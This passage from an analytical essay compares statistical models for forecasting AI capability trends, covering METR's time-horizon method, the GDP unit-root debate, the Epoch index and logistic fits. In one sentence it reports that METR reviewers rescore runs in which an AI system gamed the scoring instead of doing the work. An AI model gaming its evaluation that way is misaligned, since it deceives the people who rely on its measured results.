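| Steps ahead | Time ahead | Trend-stationary | Random walk |
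|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 months | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 7 | 1.5 years | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| 14 | 3 years | 1.8 | 6.3 |
| 28 | 6 years | 2.2 | 24 |

The models give nearly the same uncertainty for the next AI system. Three years out, one analyst would report an error of less than a factor of two and the other an error of more than a factor of six, though both fitted the same kind of straight line. The models fitted to Johnson's black bear data also gave similar results for the first year and then diverged.

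The choice of model also determines how much a surprising result should change the forecast. Suppose a new AI system has twice the time horizon that the trend predicted. If the series is trend-stationary and the trend line is well known, the next system should be back near the line. If the series is a random walk, every later forecast doubles, and at METR's long-run rate every future milestone moves 196 days closer. Refitting the models after the surprise reduces this contrast but doesn't remove it. In the 15-system example, the forecast for about three years later rises by half a doubling in the trend-stationary model and by almost two doublings in the random walk, where the surprise also raises the estimated drift.

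When an AI system does better than expected, only part of the surprise seems likely to last. Developers keep the methods that made the system better and build on them, but some of the surprise is measurement error, and a lucky score for one system doesn't make the next one better. A sensible model would probably let the true level follow something like a random walk and add measurement error, so that forecasts rise by only part of each surprise. The analyst would then have to decide how large that part should be, which is hard with 15 data points. Ecologists had the same trouble separating real changes in a population from counting errors.

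Charts that show only record-setting systems make surprising results look more permanent than they are. A record can never be lower than the one before it, so a lucky measurement remains the level to beat until another system exceeds it.

### The long argument over GDP

Economists have debated this choice for more than forty years. Until the early 1980s, they usually treated recessions and booms as temporary departures from a steady growth path. In *Trends and random walks in macroeconomic time series* (1982), Nelson and Plosser tested 14 series, as Campbell and Perron recount, and their results helped persuade many economists that shocks to output are largely permanent. A series in which shocks have permanent effects is said to have a unit root. In Johnson's terms, its dominant eigenvalue λ is exactly 1, so nothing pulls the series back after a shock.

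The evidence for a unit root in output was mostly that tests had failed to reject one. The usual test assumes a unit root and rejects it only if the data clearly contradict it. Failing to reject a unit root is therefore a weak reason to believe in one, especially if the test would often fail to reject a unit root that isn't there.

Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, showed how much the answer depended on the shape of the trend. When Perron allowed the trend line one change, either a drop in level at the 1929 crash or a change in slope after the 1973 oil shock, the tests rejected a unit root for most of the series. Fluctuations now seemed temporary, apart from those one or two historic events. However, a trend with a rare break is similar to a random walk with a rare large shock. Zivot and Andrews, in *Further Evidence on the Great Crash,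 the Oil Price Shock*, disputed Perron's assumption that the break dates were chosen independently of the data. An analyst who picks a break date after looking at the chart favors the broken trend, and the same concern applies to breaks in AI trends.

In *The Uncertain Unit Root in Real GNP*, Rudebusch (1993) fitted a trend-stationary model and a unit-root model to quarterly data on American output per person from 1948 to 1988. Both fitted well, with errors of about the same size. But five years after a shock, only 15% of it remained in the trend-stationary model, while in the unit-root model it had grown to 159% of its original size.

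Rudebusch then simulated 10,000 histories from each model and applied the standard test to each history. For the real data, the test statistic was −2.98, where lower values count against a unit root. The unit-root model produced a value at least that low in 15% of its histories, and the trend-stationary model produced one at least that high in 22%. The real result was therefore not unusual under either model, so the test could not distinguish between them. Estimates from short samples tend to understate persistence, so Rudebusch also corrected for this bias. The correction raised the share of a shock remaining after five years in the trend-stationary model to 37%, but it did not make the test more decisive.

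These series had about 160 observations, roughly ten times the number of AI systems in the example above. Rudebusch concluded that economists should acknowledge their uncertainty about both the unit root and the size of lasting effects, and cited in support a 1990 paper by Christiano and Eichenbaum on unit roots in output, subtitled "Do We Know, and Do We Care?"

Diebold and Senhadji (1996), in *Deterministic vs. Stochastic Trend in U.S. GNP, Yet Again*, objected that forecasters have to care which model is right, because the two give different long-run forecasts. They also argued that the tests become informative over long enough spans of data. This agrees with the algebra for bends, where adding years helps more than adding data points. But a longer series must reach back to an economy with different institutions and less reliable statistics, and the analyst has to assume that one process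 governed the whole period.

The stakes became clear in 2009, when the Obama administration forecast a strong recovery from the financial crisis. Greg Mankiw argued that a likely unit root made a return to the old path doubtful, and Brad DeLong and Paul Krugman immediately disagreed. Johnson counts nearly 2,000 studies in this field and finds no consensus. He takes this as a sign that more research won't settle population regulation either. That inference is only suggestive, because a literature can also stay divided when the question is vague or new papers are easy to write. Rudebusch's simulation is better evidence, since it shows directly that the data could have come from either model.

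### What many short series can show together

Studying many similar series together may help when each one is too short. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tried this with the costs of technologies such as transistors, solar panels, chemicals and DNA sequencing. They began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly been falling. Many of the series had only 15 to 20 annual values, too few for a useful unit-root test on each series.

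They assumed that every technology follows a random walk with drift, each with its own drift and volatility. From successive past dates, they forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, estimating the drift from the previous five yearly changes. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with what happened, dividing each error by the technology's volatility to put all the errors on a common scale.

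The squared errors grew with distance roughly as τ + τ²/*m*, as a random walk predicts, but they were about twice as large as a simple random walk implied. Farmer and Lafond could match them by letting part of each year's shock carry over into the next year's change, so that a surprising fall in cost tends to bring a further fall. Some of this carryover may come from the data, because averaging prices over a year can create it. Using more past data improved the forecasts, up to the longest window they could test widely, 16 years, which suggests that the rates of improvement were fairly stable.

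Solar panels had become about 10% cheaper each year since 1980, and Farmer and Lafond expected this to continue. Yet even with 33 yearly changes in their data, they gave a 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

Pooling assumes that the 53 technologies share one type of process, and Farmer and Lafond say they cannot tell whether their model is correctly specified. They used the same carry-over for every technology because the individual series were too short to estimate it. They successfully tested the typical size of forecast errors across technologies, but a particular technology could still behave differently.

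AI may be such a case. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies are also more volatile, and METR's series has grown faster than costs fell for any of the 53 technologies they studied. If their fitted relationship held at METR's growth rate, it would imply shocks of about 1.4 doublings per year, compared with about 1.1 in the random-walk example above. This check is rough at best, because a time horizon is not a cost, but it gives no reason to think the example exaggerates the uncertainty.

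Searches of preprints posted since 2025 turn up no paper that fits a random walk to an AI capability series or tests such a series for a unit root. The closest papers study other quantities. *The "Gold Rush" in AI and Robotics Patenting Activity* (2026) tests patent counts for permanent shocks and breaks, and *Code, Capital, and Clusters* (2026) uses four time-series models to forecast the number of AI companies in the United Kingdom up to 2030.

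Analysts usually forecast AI capabilities by extrapolating a straight line. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many benchmarks into one scale, estimates that the best AI systems gain 0.55 units per year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. Over three years, that interval alone implies a gain of 1.35 to 2 units. A random walk model would add uncertainty from shocks during those years. A pooled test like Farmer and Lafond's could in principle use many benchmarks in place of many technologies, but the benchmarks would not be independent, because the same new AI system often raises scores on all of them at once.

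### Which conclusions should hold up

When the points are evenly spaced, the quadratic has the same average slope over the observed period as the straight line, whatever the value of *c*. A random walk estimates the rate from only the first and last points, but the estimate is usually similar when the series has a clear trend.

The current growth rate is less certain. In the 15-system example, which assumes growth at METR's long-run rate, a straight-line fit gives a doubling time of 6 to 7 months, within one standard error. If the fit allows a bend, the doubling time at the end of the series could be anywhere from 5 to 9 months. Under a random-walk model, even the underlying average rate is this uncertain, because a few lucky shocks can look like fast growth. So different models should agree about how fast AI systems have improved, but agree less about whether that rate is a stable property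 of the process.

In forecasts a few months ahead, noise and curvature cause errors of about the same size. The forecast for the next system is typically off by a factor of about 1.5 under either noise model, and changing the curvature by one standard error changes a six-month forecast by a factor of 1.4.

Forecasts of when a trend will reach a given level are less reliable than forecasts of the level itself, because a small change in a slowing curve can delay that date by a long time. If the straight line is extended, it reaches twice its endpoint in about 6 months. A curve reaches that same level in 4 months if its curvature is one standard error above zero, and in 13 months if it is one standard error below.

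The straight line reaches a level a thousand times higher in 5.4 years. One standard error of upward curvature shortens this to 3.3 years, while with the same amount of downward curvature the curve never reaches that level. A quadratic that turns down is an unrealistic forecast of AI progress, but a logistic with a ceiling below that level never reaches it either. Even an analyst who is certain that the trend is straight must choose a noise model. The standard error of the 5.4-year estimate is about half a year under the trend-stationary model and more than two years under the random walk.

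## How the measured quantity is built from test results

METR estimates each AI system's time horizon by fitting a curve to its test results, before anyone fits a trend to the horizons. Choosing that curve takes the same kind of judgement as choosing a trend line. The Epoch Capabilities Index involves a similar step, but its scale is less constrained.

### From passes and failures to hours

METR's 228 tasks fall into about 80 families of similar tasks and take people from a second to more than 20 hours. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times of people's successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give two hours. An ordinary average would give times about 25% higher, as Thomas Kwa of METR notes in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026). METR has no valid measurement for 29% of the tasks and uses an expert's estimate instead, according to Nguyen and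 Fithian. Long tasks are the least likely to have been measured. When METR enlarged the suite in January 2026, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

Each AI system then attempts each task, usually six to eight times. Reviewers at METR look for runs in which a system gamed the scoring instead of doing the work, and rescore them where necessary. Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, sets out the rest of the calculation in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026). If *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the human time, METR's logistic curve amounts to

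*p* / (1 − *p*) = (*h*/*t*)^β

The left side is the odds of success. They are even when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how fast the odds fall as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6 it is about 0.6, so doubling a task's length cuts the odds by roughly a third.

METR estimates *h* and β separately for each AI system by finding the values that make the observed passes and failures most probable. It weights each task by 1 divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

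Solving the formula for *t* gives the horizon at any success rate. For 80% it is

*t*₈₀ = *h* / 4^(1/β)

When β is 0.6, the divisor is about 10, so a 50% horizon of 12 hours implies an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. The 80% horizon is thus not a separate measurement. Kwa points out that, as a result, an AI system's 80% horizon can even fall when the system gets better at tasks it rarely solves, because the curve becomes shallower.

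Success rates on tasks near a system's 50% horizon vary widely, rather than being close to 50% on each task. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, near GPT-5's horizon, METR found that GPT-5 always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across all systems and tasks, Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of the sets of repeated attempts, the attempts all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if attempts were independent. Repeating a task therefore adds much less information than the number of runs suggests, so the number of different tasks matters most.

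METR accounts for this in its interval by using a bootstrap, which draws task families at random with replacement, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and refits the curve to each resampled dataset. The middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval. For Claude Opus 4.5, the estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes and the interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Kwa writes of having no idea whether the true value is 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

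The bootstrap treats the human times as exact and the logistic curve as the right shape. ErnestScribbler found that random uncertainty in the human times widens the intervals by only 14%. Systematic errors matter more, because the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 if the measured times were off in one direction by as much as one person typically differs from another. METR also discards failed human attempts, and counting them would raise horizons by 28–47%.

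### A mistake and some defensible alternatives

Barry wrote the note after METR found a mistake in its own calculation. Until 3 March 2026, the fitting procedure included regularisation, a penalty that pulled the slope β towards zero and made every curve a little too shallow. This raised the 50% horizon for strong AI systems and lowered it for weak ones, which fail most tasks. For example, if a strong system solves 80% of one-hour tasks, a curve with a slope of 0.7 falls to 50% at about 7 hours, while a curve with a slope of 0.6 falls to 50% at 10 hours.

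Correcting the mistake lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less. A 20% drop is about a third of a doubling, or six weeks of progress at a doubling time of 4.3 months. That is small compared with the interval for any one system, but the mistake had inflated the most recent horizons most, and those are where analysts look for acceleration.

Most of the other choices Barry examined were matters of judgement. The logistic curve gives very short tasks a success rate close to 100%, yet AI systems sometimes fail them. A failure with a predicted probability of 1 in 1,000 lowers the log-likelihood three times as much as one with a predicted probability of 1 in 10, so a few failures on very short tasks are enough to flatten the whole curve. To test this, Barry changed Claude Opus 4.6's record to show it passing every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12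 hours to 9, even though the altered record was better than the real one.

Barry then tried about ten other ways of relating success to task length. Some gave all AI systems the same slope, some allowed a small chance of failure on even the easiest task, and some dropped the formula and smoothed the observed success rates. For recent systems, these alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. When Barry held out whole families of tasks and used each method to predict the results on them, the logistic curve with a shared slope did best. That curve gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of a little over 8 hours.

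About 15% of the tasks are public, so an AI system could have seen them in training. Dropping these tasks changes the 50% horizon by 5–10% for most systems, but cuts it by 40% for Claude Opus 4.6. Nearly all of that cut comes from a few research-engineering tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 solved almost every time and its predecessor mostly failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and Barry found no sign that the system had memorised them. The more likely explanation is that Claude Opus 4.6 is good at that sort of task, and that a few tasks can move a horizon by hours.

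The human times are also noisy. Barry estimates that 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are probably due partly to error, as with any extreme values in noisy data, and this inflates the horizons of the best systems. To estimate this effect, Barry added more noise, measured how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The result is very uncertain, and the reduction for the best systems could be anywhere from 0% to 60%.

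| Calculation for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected method | 11 h 59 min |
| One slope for all AI systems | about 8 h 20 min |
| Adjusted for noise in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

All of these values lie inside METR's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, though the last one barely does. This is only weak reassurance, because the interval is so wide that very different estimates would fit inside it, and all of the alternatives in the table shift the estimate in the same direction. They also mainly affect the newest AI systems. The noise adjustment, for example, hardly changes the 50% horizon of any system released before Claude Opus 4.5.

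This matters less over a longer trend. Going from 12 hours to 7 is a change of about 0.7 doublings. Seven years at METR's long-run rate contain 13 doublings, so an error of that size at the end changes the average rate by around 5%. One year with a doubling time of 4.3 months contains only 2.8 doublings, so the same error is a quarter of the growth. Kwa defends the long-run rate on similar grounds, because the task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000. But Kwa also passes on a warning from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that systematic errors in the times of long tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

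Barry concludes that the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of analysis. METR's selection of tasks often changes a horizon by a factor of two in either direction, more than any of the alternative curves does, even though the tasks are all of roughly the same kind. When METR applied its method to other fields, horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, but their growth was similarly exponential.

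### Whether human time measures difficulty

METR's curve assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI system by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and let the data determine the relationship:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β*f*(log₂ *t*)

Here α is the AI system's ability, and *f* converts human time into difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian took *f* to be a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, and required only that it never decrease as human time increases. All 26 AI systems share the same *f* and the same β. METR had also tried splines, but it fitted a separate one for each system, which probably left too little data for each. In a fuller version of their model, Nguyen and Fithian also let tasks of equal length differ in difficulty and accounted for the fact that repeated attempts at a task nearly always have the same result.

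The fitted *f* is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. In that range, tasks that take people longer are barely harder for AI systems. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

An exaggerated example shows how this can distort a trend. Suppose that crossing the flat region takes one unit of ability, that each doubling elsewhere also takes one unit, and that AI systems gain one unit every six months. Their horizon would double from 1 minute to 2 in the first six months, jump fifteenfold to 30 minutes in the next six as they crossed the flat region, and then resume doubling. An analyst would see a burst of progress even though ability had risen at a constant pace.

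Nguyen and Fithian tested their curves on held-out task families, using twelve combinations of scoring rule and task weighting. Both of their versions beat the shared-slope logistic on all twelve, and the shared-slope logistic beat METR's standard method on eleven. Most of the improvement comes from AI systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these systems fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest systems, the three curves almost coincide, so using the better model does little to settle how long a 2026 system's horizon is.

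Nguyen and Fithian took the abilities (α) from their fuller version, stretched and shifted them to match the logarithm of METR's horizons, and obtained nearly the same chart, with an R² of 0.996. Surprisingly, METR's published horizons are closer to these abilities than to the improved horizons. Because METR's straight-line assumption averages over the flat region, its horizons track general success on the suite better than they track hours. The chart is therefore more reliable for comparing AI systems than for reading a value such as "15 minutes" literally.

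### Two meanings of 80% success

When tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty, "80% success on one-hour tasks" can mean two things, which Moss distinguishes. The *typical* 80% horizon is the task length at which an AI system has an 80% chance of solving a task of average difficulty for that length. The *marginal* 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds on 80% of attempts at randomly chosen tasks of that length.

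The marginal horizon is shorter because success cannot exceed 100%. For example, three tasks of equal length might differ in difficulty by steps of two units of log odds. If the success rate is 80% on the middle task, it is 97% on the easier one and 35% on the harder one. The easier task's rate is 17 percentage points above the middle one's and the harder task's is 45 points below, so the average of all three is 71%. If the middle task's success rate is 50%, the differences cancel and the two definitions agree.

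Moss found that the typical and marginal horizons differed by roughly a factor of ten at 80%. Moss regarded the marginal horizon as the one that matters in practice, and argued that METR had computed the typical one and so greatly overstated what AI systems could do reliably. METR staff replied in the comments that their fit uses every task at a given length, including the hard ones, so the variation in difficulty already makes the curve shallower and shortens the 80% horizon. Moss accepted that METR's figure was not the typical horizon, but doubted that it was the marginal one either, because METR never explicitly averages over the variation in difficulty.

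For the newest AI system in that analysis, probably Claude Opus 4.5, Moss's model gave a typical 80% horizon of about 110 minutes and a marginal one of about 5 minutes. METR had published 42 minutes. A statistician working with METR had also estimated the marginal horizon with a different Bayesian model, and got results about twice as high as METR's. The difference may come from tasks whose human completion times were guessed. Moss's model treats errors in those guesses as real variation in difficulty, which lowers the marginal horizon, whereas the statistician's model handles those tasks separately. That seems a good reason to distrust the 5-minute figure. It also means that 80% horizons depend far more on the model than 50% horizons do, even though both come from the same runs.

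### When the tasks run out

A test stops distinguishing between test-takers once they can do nearly all of it. The January 2026 update more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more in METR's test suite, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated.

In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours and a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long. Suppose those five were the only evidence, each was 16 hours long, and the slope was 0.6. A system that solved two of them would have a horizon of 8 hours, one that solved three would have 31 hours, and one that solved four would have 161 hours. The shorter tasks make the actual estimate more stable, but only through the assumed shape of the curve, which nobody can check beyond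 the longest task. This is why Barry's alternative curves disagreed most about the best system.

The following month METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR judged the results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance, based partly on information about past trends and a little evidence from Anthropic. This is a sensible way to assess one AI system, but counting the assessment as new evidence that the trend has continued would be circular.

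METR has since added longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information on the update, which Kinniment and colleagues published in November. On the new suite, recent AI systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and the length of tasks that AI can finish doubles every 3.6 months. The longer tasks restore some of the suite's ability to measure the most capable systems. But few people will take a timed test that lasts a week or more, so the human times for such tasks are likely to be estimates. Estimates in the older suite were often wrong by a factor of two or three.

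### How the Epoch Capabilities Index gets its units

The ECI has no human times to lean on. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind it, models an AI system's average score on a benchmark as

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

where σ is the logistic function, *C* is the AI system's capability, and *D* and α are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. Few AI systems from 2023 and 2026 have taken the same benchmarks, so the scale depends on chains of overlap.

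Three hypothetical AI systems are released a year apart. The oldest scores 50% on one benchmark and the middle one scores 90%. On a harder benchmark, the middle system scores 20% and the newest scores 50%. If both benchmarks have a slope of 1, the gaps in capability are the differences in log odds, 2.2 and then 1.4, so progress has slowed. If the easier benchmark has a slope of 2, the same scores give a first gap of only 1.1, so progress has sped up. Results from other AI systems help determine the slopes, but where benchmarks overlap only a little, a claim about acceleration can depend on those slopes.

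Even perfect data would not determine the scale's unit or zero point. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty leaves each predicted score the same, as does multiplying them all by 10 and dividing the slopes by 10. Epoch AI therefore sets the scale by fixing the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which makes one ECI point a twentieth of the distance between them. Other anchors would give a different number for the yearly gain. A finding that the gain doubled after some date would still hold, because shifting and stretching the scale affects both periods equally.

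### Straight on one scale, bent on another

Rescaling a measure can change the shape of its trend if it does more than shift or stretch the values. The table shows a hypothetical AI system under METR's formula, with β set to 0.5 and a horizon that doubles every six months.

| Year | Doublings since start | 50% horizon | Success on 16-minute tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 min | 20% |
| 1 | 2 | 4 min | 33% |
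| 2 | 4 | 16 min | 50% |
| 3 | 6 | 64 min | 67% |
| 4 | 8 | 256 min | 80% |

Progress is steady when measured in doublings, accelerates when measured in minutes, and speeds up slightly and then slows down when measured in success rates. Every column puts the five years in the same order and describes the same AI system, so no task result could show that one column has the right shape.

Analysts who claim that AI progress is accelerating usually mean that growth is superexponential, but this also depends on the scale used to measure progress. Suppose ability rises by one unit every six months, going from one-hour to two-hour tasks requires one more unit of ability, and each further doubling requires 20% less additional ability than the one before. The doubling times are then 6 months, 4.8, 3.8, 3.1 and so on. They add up to 30 months, after which the horizon is infinite, although a chart of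 ability would show a straight line throughout.

The opposite could happen if long tasks bring new kinds of difficulty, such as coordinating with other people. Nguyen and Fithian see no prior reason for the nearly straight-line relationship between log time and difficulty to continue past the present range of tasks. They also note that checks on a straight-line model would not reveal a change.

Acceleration can still be meaningful. People pay for human work by the hour, so a manager deciding what to delegate has a reason to care about hours, though Kwa warns that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work that AI systems can take over. A claim that "capabilities" are accelerating should name its scale, because without one it can't be true or false. It should also give some reason for caring about that scale, and it is more convincing if it holds on a second scale built from different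 data.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2023, AI researchers had a version of this argument about size instead of time. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) lists tasks, including arithmetic, on which small AI systems scored near zero and larger ones suddenly did well. It calls an ability emergent if smaller systems lack it and larger ones have it. If such jumps were common, nobody could predict what the next large system could do.

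Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring produced many of the jumps. Suppose an answer has ten symbols and earns credit only if all are right. As the chance of getting each symbol right rises from 60% to 70%, 80% and 90%, the chance of a fully correct answer rises from 0.6% to 3%, 11% and 35%. When they rescored arithmetic answers by how many symbols were wrong, the sudden improvement became gradual. More than 92% of the emergent abilities they found in one large collection of benchmarks appeared under just two all-or-nothing metrics. They also produced apparent jumps in image-recognition systems by choosing a strict enough metric.

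Wei answered that for many tasks people want the exact answer, and that a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. The smooth metric is better for predicting how the next AI system will perform, though the exact-match metric may be closer to what a user notices.

Later work made the mirage explanation look incomplete. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues found that performance on some tasks stayed at the level of guessing until an AI system's training loss fell below a threshold, even under continuous metrics. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer and colleagues found that scores on multiple-choice tests depend on how much probability an AI system gives to a few particular wrong answers, and that this probability changes with scale much less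 predictably than the probability of the right answer. A smoother metric removes some jumps, but the analyst still has to find out how the smooth quantity translates into the result people care about.

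## Exponential, faster or levelling off: curves fitted to time horizons

Once METR has estimated the horizons, an analyst still has to choose which curve to fit to them and how to measure each point's distance from it. Three analyses from 2025 and early 2026 made these choices differently, which explains much of their disagreement about where growth was heading.

### A straight line through the logarithms

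Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a revised version of METR's original paper, fitted the formula

log *h* = α + β*d*

where *h* is the 50% horizon and *d* the release date. They used 12 frontier AI systems, from GPT-2 in February 2019, with a horizon of 2 seconds, to o3 in April 2025, with 110 minutes. Ordinary least squares gave them α and β, the values that make the squared gaps in log *h* add up to as little as possible. The doubling time came out at 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240 days.

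R², the share of the variation in log *h* that the line accounts for, is at least 0.96 in the revised paper, and Ge and colleagues quote METR's figure as 0.98. These values are high partly because the horizons vary so much, spanning almost 12 doublings. Even with an R² of 0.98, a typical system lies about half a doubling from the line. A high R² over such a range rules out curves of a very different shape, but it gives little evidence of whether the trend bends gently.

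Kwa and colleagues compared the exponential with two curves of very different shape, a straight line in plain minutes and a hyperbola. A straight line from GPT-2 to o3 would put GPT-4's horizon at more than an hour in March 2023, but the measured value was about 4 minutes. The hyperbola rises to infinity at a finite date *T*. In its simplest form, *h* = *A*/(*T* − *d*), where *h* is the horizon and *d* the date, the horizon can rise 3,300-fold in the six years from GPT-2 to o3 only if *T* falls less than a day after o3's release. Neither curve was a plausible alternative, so the exponential's better fit did not show that it was also better than curves of similar shape.

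Kwa and colleagues did not fit close alternatives to the exponential, such as a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself increases, or a logistic, which levels off. They argued that with 12 systems and such a good two-parameter fit, extra parameters would be more likely to capture noise than to improve predictions. They added that, without any sign of levelling off, nobody could predict whether or when growth would plateau. This is a reasonable argument from simplicity. METR's website goes further and calls the logistic a poor fit because growth has shown no sign of slowing. That is incorrect, since a logistic with a high enough ceiling fits as well as the exponential does.

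Better evidence for the straight line came from the order in which METR collected the data. In exploratory work, it had measured only systems from 2023 and 2024, on tasks of a minute or more. Their horizons doubled about every six months, but those of the 2024 systems alone doubled about every three, so METR did not trust the trend. It then wrote 66 very short tasks to measure GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The trend from the newer systems, extended backwards, roughly matched the older systems' horizons. The method does not use release dates to estimate horizons, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, so it could not have produced this agreement by itself.

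The fitted line may have understated recent growth. The newest system, o3, lay further above it than noise would easily explain (p = 0.006), and Kwa and colleagues noted that growth might have sped up since 2024.

### Levelling off, measured in minutes

Ge and colleagues fitted the curve that METR had left out:

*h* = γσ(δ₁*d* + δ₂)

Here σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1, and γ is the ceiling. They fitted the curve to 15 frontier systems, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which was released in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where the horizon gains the most minutes per month, fell on 6 June 2025. They present this as a correction to METR, which they understood to have fitted a logistic curve and found an inflection far in the future. The revised METR paper reports no such fit.

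The logistic had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. The square roots of these figures give a typical error of about 5 minutes for the logistic and 18 minutes for the exponential. Ge and colleagues give no units, but the errors must be in minutes, because a typical error of 5 hours would be as long as the longest horizon measured by January 2026, which Cotra puts at about five hours.

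Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favours the logistic, because they fitted it by minimising squared error in minutes, while METR minimised squared error in logarithms. An exponential fitted in minutes would have scored better than 340, but they do not report one.

Whether error is measured in minutes or in logarithms also determines how much each AI system affects the fitted curve. Suppose a curve misses both GPT-5, at 137 minutes, and GPT-4, at 4 minutes, by 20%. The two misses are equal in logarithms, but in minutes they are 27 and 0.8, so after squaring, GPT-5's miss counts about 1,200 times as much. Because the earliest systems hardly affect a curve fitted in minutes, it describes the last year or two of the data and is almost unconstrained before that.

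We need the curve's ceiling to judge how far off its early part can be. Ge and colleagues do not report the ceiling, but we can estimate it because a logistic curve is at exactly half its ceiling at the inflection. In *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) lists METR's horizons on either side of the inflection date as 92 minutes for o3, which METR had by then revised down from 110 minutes, and 110 minutes for Grok 4, released in July 2025. The fitted curve typically misses by 5 minutes, so it should pass between these two values or close to them, which puts the ceiling at roughly 3 to 3.7 hours.

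A logistic curve with a ceiling of 3.5 hours that also passes through o1's horizon of 39 minutes in December 2024 would give GPT-2 a horizon of about a tenth of a millisecond, whereas METR measured 2 seconds. On a logarithmic scale, the curve is off by 14 doublings, more than the whole rise from GPT-2 to o3. In minutes, it is off by only 0.03, which has no visible effect on the curve's score.

Logarithms suit this series better than raw values because the measurement errors are proportional to the time horizons. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from under 2 hours to more than 20 hours, while any error for GPT-2 would be less than a minute. An analyst could reasonably give recent systems more weight, since older ones may be a poor guide to how developers make progress now, but can do so openly by dropping the old systems and keeping the logarithms.

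Whether growth counts as slowing down depends on the choice of scale. A logistic curve's doubling time lengthens throughout, and by the inflection point it is twice what it was at the start. Two months after Ge and colleagues' inflection date, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put METR's doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, which would mean growth was speeding up.

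### Two technologies multiplied together

Ge and colleagues did not rest their case on the single logistic. They also proposed a reason for a plateau, with a model to match:

*h* = γ₁*b*(*d*)(1 + γ₂*r*(*d*))

The factor *b* stands for the quality of the base AI system, and *r* stands for its training to reason step by step and applies only to systems that have had this training. Both factors follow logistic curves. In the model, progress on base systems levels off as scaling becomes too expensive, then reasoning training drives progress until it levels off too. The argument for multiplying the factors is that reasoning is worth little without a strong base system.

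They fitted this model to the individual passes and failures. The inflection point for base systems was 21 November 2024, shortly after the first reasoning system, and the one for reasoning was 6 June 2026. The error was 204 squared minutes, compared with 512 when they replaced the two logistic curves with splines and 2,875 when they used exponentials. They took this ranking as a sign that logistic growth was more plausible.

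The last figure is a reason to doubt the ranking. If γ₂ is close to zero, the version with exponentials becomes METR's own curve, which scored 340. A more flexible model can do that much worse only because Ge and colleagues optimised it for something other than the error in the table. The scores therefore depend more on what each model was optimised for than on which shape is right.

A theorem in the paper shows how a series of breakthroughs can look exponential for a while. Growth is modelled as the product of several logistic curves with the same steepness and evenly spaced inflections. With three curves, the growth rate on a logarithmic scale starts at three units, one for each curve, because all three are rising exponentially. It falls by about one unit each time a curve passes its inflection, and ends near zero. The doubling time therefore lengthens in steps, and only new breakthroughs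 can keep it constant. The fitted model is less rigid, because reasoning arrives partway through and can bring a burst of growth.

The product model seems a more serious alternative than the single logistic, because its shape comes from a claim about how AI systems improve. If gains from reasoning don't run out, or if something else replaces them, that claim is wrong and the plateau won't occur.

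### What happened to the forecasts

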